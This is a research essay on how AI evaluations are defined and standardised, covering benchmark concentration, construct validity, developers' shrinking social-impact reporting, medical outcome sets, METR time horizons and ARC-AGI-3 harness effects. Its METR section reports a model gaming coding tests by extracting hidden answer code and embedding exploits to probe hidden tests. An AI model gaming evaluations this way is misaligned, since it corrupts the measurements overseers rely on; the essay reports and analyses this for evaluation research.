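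The weights inside a metric can decide which model ranks first, as they can in a total score for several harms. A detection cost function usually weighs missed events against false alarms. Suppose model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2% of ordinary images, while model B misses 4% and raises false alarms on 12%. If emergencies and ordinary images are equally common and both errors count equally, A has the lower total, 12 against 16. If a missed emergency counts five times as much as a false alarm, B has the lower total, 32 against 52. A fire service and a company that sells security cameras might reasonably want different weights, so a common metric makes the models comparable only for users who accept its weights.

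AITE also relies on organisations volunteering models. NIST wants to include leading commercial and open-source systems, but it names the submitting organisations when it publishes results, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score could decide not to submit its model. At launch, NIST had results for just one model, an open-source one from autumn 2025. It also warns that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new tasks.

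AITE's first tasks measure useful technical skills, not the harms that concern frontier safety evaluators. They involve no human participants and don't test whether someone can remove a model's safeguards. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, so this could change. For now, AITE is a promising way to bring in people who have data and expertise, but a team studying biological uplift can't use it to get the participants or the unrestricted model it needs.

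### Which evaluators gain

Shared definitions help most when designing the test is the largest part of the work and the model is publicly available, as when a university group or small non-profit wants to run benchmarks. Such a group can save more than half of a modest budget, and under the California and Illinois laws it can publish without anyone's approval. Specialists with valuable data can gain even more if a body such as NIST runs the test for them.

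Teams that run human trials gain less from the library relative to their costs. A tested task could spare them an expensive mistake and make their results easier to combine with those of other studies. They would still have to pay participants, so a funder that wants more uplift studies would have to finance the studies as well as the library.

Developers mostly decide who can test a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards, or try to break the safeguards. Evaluators need access to the model and a promise that they won't be punished for this work. A standard definition might help them negotiate, because a developer can see exactly what an established test involves, but it doesn't give them the right to run it.

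Commercial auditors are likely to benefit from common definitions because they could reuse the same procedures with many clients. Newcomers would benefit too if regulators publish clear criteria that a small firm can meet. Evaluators who think the recognised measure is wrong could lose. Today they compete with other people's homemade tests, but once auditors have to follow a recognised standard, these evaluators would first have to persuade a regulator or a standards body to accept their own measure.

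## Whether standards have narrowed measurement in practice

To show that a standard had narrowed measurement, a researcher would count the harms or abilities that evaluators test before and after they adopt it, then compare the change with the change in a similar field that has no standard. Most research on AI has a weaker design, in which researchers count how often people use each test, check what the tests measure, or record what developers report. These studies can show that measurement is narrow, but they can't easily show why, because cost, publicity and ease of scoring could all narrow it too.

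AI also has few formal outcome standards to study. The nearest equivalents are popular benchmarks, which nobody has to use but on which reviewers and competitors expect to see results.

### Popular datasets before chatbots

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined how machine learning researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue that Facebook's AI researchers and volunteers compiled. The main analysis covered 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers, across 133 tasks such as face recognition.

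For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when papers use every dataset equally and 1 when they all use the same one. The formula is

G = (sum of the differences in use between every ordered pair of datasets) / (2 × number of datasets × total uses)

Suppose papers use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360, so G = 360 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.45. The small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues applied raises this to 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less for language tasks.

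Researchers also often used datasets created for other tasks, which made up at least 57.8% of dataset uses in more than half of the tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used datasets designed for it. Most tasks had plenty of new datasets of their own, but researchers used these less than datasets from other tasks. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

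Attention narrowed during those years, but Koch and colleagues observed a trend and did not compare tasks that had an agreed benchmark with tasks that didn't. They suggest other causes. Large datasets are expensive to build, and some need medical records or logs from self-driving cars, which few institutions have. Language data may be easier to collect, which could explain why concentration rose less in that field. They consider some concentration healthy, because researchers have to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is good.

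The coefficient can rise even when measurement broadens. If papers use four datasets 25 times each, the coefficient is 0. If researchers then create four more datasets on neglected topics, and one paper uses each, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.53, even though twice as many topics now have a test and the original datasets have lost no users. Counts of dataset use therefore need to be read alongside counts of what the datasets cover.

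### Concentration since then

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar imbalance. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. This is weak confirmation, because the figures also come from Papers With Code. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of those in robotics used the same dataset, KITTI. But a paper can use both a popular dataset and a specialised one, so these figures don't show that researchers stopped measuring other things.

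Researchers have built more tests for language models while relying more on a few well-known ones. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that benchmark papers grew from 10.07% of the papers in its database in 2022 to 18.16% in the part of 2025 it covers. Over roughly the same period, the number of papers using the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and GSM8K rose sharply.

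Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, examined both trends using a public registry of language model benchmarks. The registry's benchmarks covered one category in 2016 and 14 by 2024. To measure influence, they scored each benchmark on its citations and its popularity on GitHub, then divided the score among its authors' institutions. Three institutions held almost half of the total. They estimate that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year, but the estimate is uncertain enough that concentration may not have changed.

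On this evidence, the range of tests grew while influence over them stayed concentrated. Coverage was still patchy, since only 13 of the 134 benchmarks that met the researchers' criteria targeted fairness or bias, and four targeted toxicity.

The influence figures are rough. Cebrian and colleagues used a language model to infer where each author worked, and they report a Gini coefficient of 0.89 in one analysis but start from 0.675 in another. Citations may also be a poor measure of how much a benchmark is used. In medicine, Barnes, Kirkham and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment* that citations of core outcome sets in five disease areas couldn't stand in for the sets' use in trials. An institution's influence is weak evidence of the range of its tests, since one laboratory could publish good benchmarks for all 14 categories.

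Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation in which evaluators prefer popular benchmarks but tire of overused ones. When nobody created new benchmarks, one came to dominate. Even a small supply of new benchmarks greatly reduced this concentration, while a stronger dislike of overused ones made little difference. If real evaluators follow the rules assumed in the simulation, funding new benchmarks would do more to prevent narrowing than discouraging the use of old ones.

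A field without a working standard can also look concentrated. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on AI models for geographic data. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and most did not share a common core. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Even so, the Gini coefficient was 0.51. This isn't strictly comparable with Koch and colleagues' median of 0.60, which they calculated task by task, but it suggests that a coefficient of that size is weak evidence of a working standard.

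In self-driving research, measurement may have narrowed more because some benchmarks are better publicized than because researchers agreed on them. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes a field in which a few highly visible benchmarks get most of the attention and researchers neglect many others. Information about the neglected ones is scattered across papers, code repositories and project pages, so people struggle to find a dataset that suits their question. A good catalogue could therefore broaden measurement even if researchers kept using the popular benchmarks.

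### What the popular tests measure

Heavy use of one test matters most when the test measures the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared their rankings of the models. Good tests of the same concept should rank the models similarly, and should agree more with each other than with tests of other concepts.

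The benchmarks often failed this check. Safety tests with the same label frequently ranked the models quite differently. Capability tests of different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as two tests of the same concept did. In some cases, a shared format (such as multiple choice) predicted agreement better than a shared concept.

The most troubling result is that BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's bias score by making it better at reasoning, without making it less biased. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases.

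This is close to what critics of shared definitions fear. Developers converged on one measure, and the harm it was meant to represent may have gone largely unmeasured. But they converged by habit, without a standards body telling them to. The researchers studied what the test measures rather than why developers chose it, which may simply be that it is familiar and easy to score. The results also don't show whether developers would otherwise have used a better bias test or none at all.

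Two bias tests can both be good and still have low agreement, because "bias" can reasonably mean several things. A committee that chose one of them as the standard would therefore be choosing one meaning of bias, even if it didn't intend to. Desai and colleagues left out tests that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so their sample may lack some of the better alternatives.

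Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, which *The Benchmark Trap* cites. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new or substantially modified benchmarks, and 29 experts recorded how each one worked.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
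| Scored answers only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

About four in ten also reused data from earlier benchmarks. Bean and colleagues note that this limits the designers' control over what they measure and makes it more likely that models saw the questions in training.

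These benchmarks are the closest AI has to a record of what researchers measure when they can choose, and most use measures that a machine can score. Ease of scoring therefore seems able to narrow measurement even without a standard. A standard could still narrow it further, but the review has no comparison group to test this. The review also omits tests that companies developed without formal peer review, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

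As a remedy, Bean and colleagues propose a checklist for designers to define the concept, state what the definition leaves out and justify their choice of task. Designers would then explain the reasoning behind their measures in a standard way, but could still choose different measures.

### What developers stopped reporting

The best evidence of narrowing over time comes from developers' reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders. It scores each report and source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores run from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to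 understand the result properly. The table gives the average scores for three subjects in developers' reports from the third quarter of each year.

| Release date | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

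Environmental reporting clearly declined. Bias reporting fell and then partly recovered, but there were so few models per quarter that the average could have moved just because different companies released them. The researchers therefore also followed individual companies, and found similar declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for example, reported bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only mentioned it vaguely for its most recent release.

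No outcome standard had required these companies to stop. Ten interviews with people at commercial and non-profit developers suggest other reasons. One interviewee said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Another said their organisation plays down bias in the current political climate. Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because it is easier to define and measure and partly because companies fear for their reputations. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

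That last remark supports the case for standards, since a required minimum might have kept environmental impacts in the reports. Several interviewees asked for standard templates or agreed frameworks. The researchers didn't count capability tests, so the study can't rule out a subtler narrowing, in which developers moved their effort from social impacts to the well-known capability benchmarks that customers compare.

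Outsiders filled some of the gaps. Their evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers found outside work by searching for these subjects, but included any developer's report that accompanied a model and scored it zero for anything it skipped. Outsiders can't fill every gap. Only 8.06% of developers' release reports mentioned the labour behind data and moderation, and outsiders published almost nothing on it, because they would need to know how many people the company employed and where.

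Some subjects remain untested even when there are hundreds of benchmarks. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 benchmarks to 41 kinds of work activity. Processing information and making decisions had the most coverage, while physical and managerial activities had no public benchmark. No standard had required the focus on information processing, which is much easier to test on a computer than managing people is. Counts like this also depend on where researchers look. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the *Evaluation Cards* collection contains too many English-language benchmarks and large commercial-scale models because its sources do.

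Popular tests don't seem to bind developers for long, at least when only convention supports them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian models get their strongest results. The best models now score too highly for these tests to separate them, which may be why developers omitted the scores, though cost or marketing could also be reasons. Developers of the leading models moved to newer tests, so MMLU and MATH-500 can no longer be used to compare those models with Indian ones.

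### Core outcome sets in medicine

Medicine has had formal outcome standards long enough to show whether researchers follow them. The best-studied example is the core outcome set for rheumatoid arthritis. According to *The COMET Handbook*, the World Health Organization and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology established it in 1994, following a 1992 conference on outcome measures. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* lists three expected benefits of such sets: trials of the same condition measure the same things, they include all the important outcomes, and researchers have less room to report only favorable outcomes. Including all the important outcomes would broaden measurement in any trial that had omitted one.

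Fifteen years after the arthritis set appeared, almost 70% of trials measured every outcome in it, and a later update reported 81%. Use rose after US and European drug regulators endorsed the set in 1996 and 1998. Endorsement probably helped, because companies want regulators to accept their trials, but use might have grown anyway as more researchers heard about the set.

Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of adoption among 337 core outcome sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from none for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Awareness seems to be part of the explanation. Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022), in *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 13 researchers who led British trials and found that knowing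 about and understanding core outcome sets were among the things that encouraged their use. If an AI institute publishes a standard outcome and does little else, there is a realistic possibility that nobody will use it, as happened with the full gout set, and it would then neither narrow measurement nor make results comparable.

The figures for rheumatoid arthritis do imply more consistent measurement, because if 81% of trials measure the full set, an analyst can combine most of them on the same outcomes. In the *Evaluation Cards* collection, by contrast, nearly all pairs of AI model and benchmark have results from only one party.

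An adoption rate can't show whether a core outcome set has narrowed what trials measure. Suppose a typical trial used to measure six outcomes, none in a new core set of four. One team adds the four and now measures ten. Another swaps four of its old outcomes for the new ones and still measures six. Both count as full adoption, but the second team no longer measures four outcomes it used to. Researchers would notice the loss only if they also counted outcomes outside the core set.

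### Questionnaires for depression and anxiety

Mental health services offer an example of a shared measure being used for more than recording results. The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire about how often patients have had symptoms of depression, and their answers are added up to give a score. *Access, accountability, and the proliferation of psychological therapy* describes its role in IAPT, an English programme that expanded access to talking therapies. Patients complete it after referral. The score is used to confirm that they are suitable for the service, to give the therapist a starting point and then to benchmark their progress.

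The paper argues that using the PHQ-9 in this way strengthens the idea that depression is a disorder with clear boundaries, an idea that also suits the kind of therapy the service provides. If that's right, a standard measure can shape how people understand what it measures, and the service may be more likely to overlook a patient whose distress doesn't fit the questions. But this is an interpretation of one programme. Nobody compared the programme with a similar service that used a different questionnaire, so the paper can't show how much of the effect came from the PHQ-9.

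The choice of questionnaire can also change the result. In *Patient-reported outcome measures in community mental health teams*, Blenkiron and Goldsmith (2019) gave patients the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety, and a scale of general wellbeing. Three months later, depression and anxiety scores had improved moderately, but wellbeing had not detectably changed (p = 0.91). A service that used only the wellbeing scale would therefore have reported no improvement.

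Only 32 of the 245 patients returned the later questionnaires, and there was no untreated group, so the study provides little evidence about whether the care worked. It does show how much information a service could lose by using only one of the three scales, though it isn't an example of a standard narrowing measurement, since the researchers used all three. A standard could prevent this loss by requiring a wellbeing scale alongside the symptom questionnaires, but patients would have more forms to fill in.

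### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Medical trials usually test a stable treatment. A drug at a given dose is the same drug ten years later, so trials from different decades can add to one body of evidence, and a standard that takes 15 years to spread is still useful. AI developers replace their models far more quickly. In the novice laboratory trial, vendors released new models before the study ended. An AI standard that spread as slowly as the arthritis set would reach most evaluators many model generations after it was written.

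People with arthritis can tell researchers which outcomes matter to them, and doctors can watch how the disease affects them. Some of the harms that worry AI evaluators, such as a novice building a virus with a chatbot's help, have no patients to ask or observe. A committee has to imagine how such a harm would happen before it can choose an outcome to measure, so it is more likely to leave out something important.

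Medicine is therefore a better guide to whether researchers will adopt a standard than to whether it will measure the right things. The arthritis and gout figures suggest that AI institutes should expect very uneven adoption, and that a regulator's backing may matter as much as the quality of the definition.

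## Whether one definition can hold while capabilities differ and change

AI models differ in what they are good at, gain new features and sometimes find ways round a test, so a definition that suits one model may not suit the next. Between June and September 2026, evaluators of two OpenAI models got very different results from the same tests, depending on how they scored or set up the attempts.

### Three time horizons for one model

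METR's main outcome for programming is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person, so a model with an 11-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked for 11 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) then published three estimates of the model's time horizon.

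| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

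The estimates differ so much because the horizon can lie well beyond the longest tasks in the test. An evaluator fits a curve to success at different task lengths and reads off where it crosses 50%. A simplified version of the curve is

odds of success = (horizon / task length)^k

where the odds are successes divided by failures and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 8 hours. If the evaluator now counts cheating as success, and this raises the eight-hour figure to 70%, the curve falls much more slowly and doesn't reach 50% until about 210 hours. A different verdict on one in five of the long attempts has multiplied the horizon by 26.

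None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures the ability to get a high score by any means, which matters for some purposes but isn't programming skill. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

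The choice of rule would matter little for a model that rarely cheats, so a standard written for earlier models could have left the rule out without anyone noticing. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It believes prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Evaluators can therefore reach a decision when one measure fails if they have other evidence, although here the other scores came from OpenAI.

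### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers from the general public established how many actions each level takes, and the AI's score on a level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is 50%, and squaring it gives a score of 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that squaring the ratio separates near-human play from much less efficient play. Credit for beating the human baseline is limited, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. The total score is the average across games.

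In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

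| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its own memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. Without those features, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and cost $26,098.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in July. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that a benchmark measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use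 the settings customers get. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Both arguments are reasonable, because they concern different interventions. Comparing models from several companies requires the same harness for all of them, while finding out what a customer or an attacker can do with Astra requires the harness it performs best with. But OpenAI also sells the interface it recommends, which is a reason for others to decide when to use it.

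Combining the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but well short of a perfect score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true on only one harness.

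ARC Prize's own definition also changed within six months. In March, ARC Prize excluded harnesses from its official leaderboard because early tests suggested that they mostly rewarded the people who built them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The March objection applies only weakly to the Provider Adapter, which contains general memory features instead of strategies for particular games. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one.

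Human performance is also reported in two ways. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games under the scoring formula. Comparing a model's score of 62.7% with the 100% reported for humans therefore compares two different outcomes.

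### One number or several

METR and ARC Prize each measure a fairly narrow ability. Some researchers want to combine many tests into one index of capability, so that they can compare models that never took the same tests. Most start from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each examinee is and how hard each question is. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapted it by treating an AI system as the examinee and a task as the question. The basic formula is

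P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 2, a model only one unit above succeeds 88% of the time.

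The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies this formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chance of success on a question with the average score on a benchmark. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Despite the missing scores, the benchmarks can be compared through models that took several of them. For example, if one model does well on an easy benchmark and poorly on a hard one, its two scores help to show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty.

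Although the index is simple, it accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. It could also place early and recent models on the same scale, which a single benchmark can't do if the early models fail every question or the recent ones answer every question correctly.

But Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one involving images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and maths.

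An index also weights its tests, even if nobody chose the weights. The table shows two hypothetical models with different strengths, and two indices that each average four tests.

| | Programming ability | Biology ability | Three programming tests, one biology test | One programming test, three biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 63.8 | 71.3 |

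Model A leads on the first index and model B on the second, although neither model has changed. The ranking depends on how many tests of each kind exist. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, and that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. An official who is worried about biological weapons and relies on the first index would focus on the wrong model.

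A profile reports each ability separately, so it can show that two models with the same average have different strengths. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales for its profiles. Multidimensional item response theory represents each model with several abilities and each question with several difficulties.

Profiles have drawbacks too. They rarely show that one model is better than another overall, and comparing models on more scales produces more false alarms. If two models are equally good on 18 independent scales and an evaluator tests each scale at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

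### What factor studies find

Researchers can partly determine how many numbers a profile needs from test results. They can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If models that are good at maths are always equally good at everything else, one factor is enough.

The results vary. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a finer set of skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem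 to measure the same thing.

The single factor may also reflect the sample of models more than the nature of AI. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 18 on spelling, arithmetic and running, the older ones would do better at all three, and one factor (roughly, age) would explain most of the results. Within a class of 15-year-olds, though, the best runner could easily be a poor speller. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size has an effect like that of age. In results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, he found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size, and that it disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size separately. Regulators usually most want to compare the largest models, and size may explain much less of the difference among those.

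*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison, testing six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. The table shows four of them. Misfit is how far each structure's predicted correlations are from the real ones. The last column is the chance that the structure ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, using answers it hasn't seen.

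| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of unseen answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the benchmark abilities can be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The fourth structure fits the data best but predicts poorly, which suggests that it has partly fitted noise. The third both fits and predicts well. On this evidence, models share a general ability, but each benchmark also measures something specific that an overall score hides. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grow, they can get better on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

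None of the structures removed all the problems. Some questions remained related to each other even after Hardy and colleagues accounted for the abilities, so a total score may count the same thing twice. Many models on the leaderboard are also modified versions of a few originals, so the 4,000 models provide less information than 4,000 independently built ones would.

A single index is therefore a reasonable way to follow broad progress over several years, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model needs safeguards against a particular harm, because averaging may hide the differences that matter for that decision.

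### Similar accuracy, different behaviour

Two models with the same score on one ability can still differ in ways that matter. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, and which model appears better can depend on which of the two is measured.

Suppose two models take a 100-question benchmark and give the same answers every time. Model A answers 78 questions correctly and model B answers 72, so A is better on these 100 questions. Only A is right on 16 of them, and only B is right on 10. If the 100 questions are a sample from a much larger set, the 95% interval for A's lead on the whole set runs from about −4 to 16 percentage points, so B could be the better model there. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on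 the larger set.

A standard has to specify which of the two it means. Someone who buys a model to answer one fixed list of questions needs the first, but almost everyone else needs the second. Only the second can still apply after evaluators replace old questions with new ones.

NIST recommends a type of statistical model that, like item response theory, estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the AI models' answers. People who write a shared test and label its questions "easy" or "hard" may therefore be wrong about what the test measures in an AI model.

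Agents with the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. One agent might always solve the same seven tasks out of ten, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 70%, but the second agent has only a 17% chance of solving any given task five times in a row. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the three tasks it fails, but wouldn't know which of the second agent's attempts to check.

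Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes four measures of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed wording or faulty software, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. If the pattern holds, a standard that defines the outcome as accuracy will increasingly overstate how far people can trust an agent to work alone.

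### When a test wears out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. Under the item response formula with a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. If both models are four units more able, they score 98.2% and 99.3%, so the same difference in ability amounts to about one answer on a test of 100 questions.

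Benchmarks can saturate within months. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described its test as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence that its designers knew of, and the best model scored 0.50%. By September, Astra had scored almost 100% in one of the two harnesses. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues listed FrontierMath Tier 4 among the most difficult benchmarks. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on it.

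Ho and colleagues warned that they were probably overestimating how hard the newest tests were. When every model scores close to zero, evaluators can tell that a test is hard but not how hard. A new test is therefore nearly as uninformative as a saturated one, and a standard outcome is most useful after models begin to score above zero and before the test saturates.

Other tests are faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, and developers long used it to compare programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, about 28% of the full set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so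 a perfect programmer might score no more than 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A score of 80% could therefore come from an excellent model whose correct solutions were rejected or a weaker one that remembered answers.

Errors in the answer key can distort some measured outcomes more than others. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, almost every agent scored higher on predicting its own failures.

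With a shared definition, more people use the same test, so someone is more likely to find such faults. But each fault also affects more results, and people who have based safety commitments or product claims on the test have a reason to keep it.

### When the model or the comparison changes

A model can change before a human uplift study is over. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a model that could install software tools when the team was designing its study. The model later began to refuse more requests, although its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer use the earlier version.

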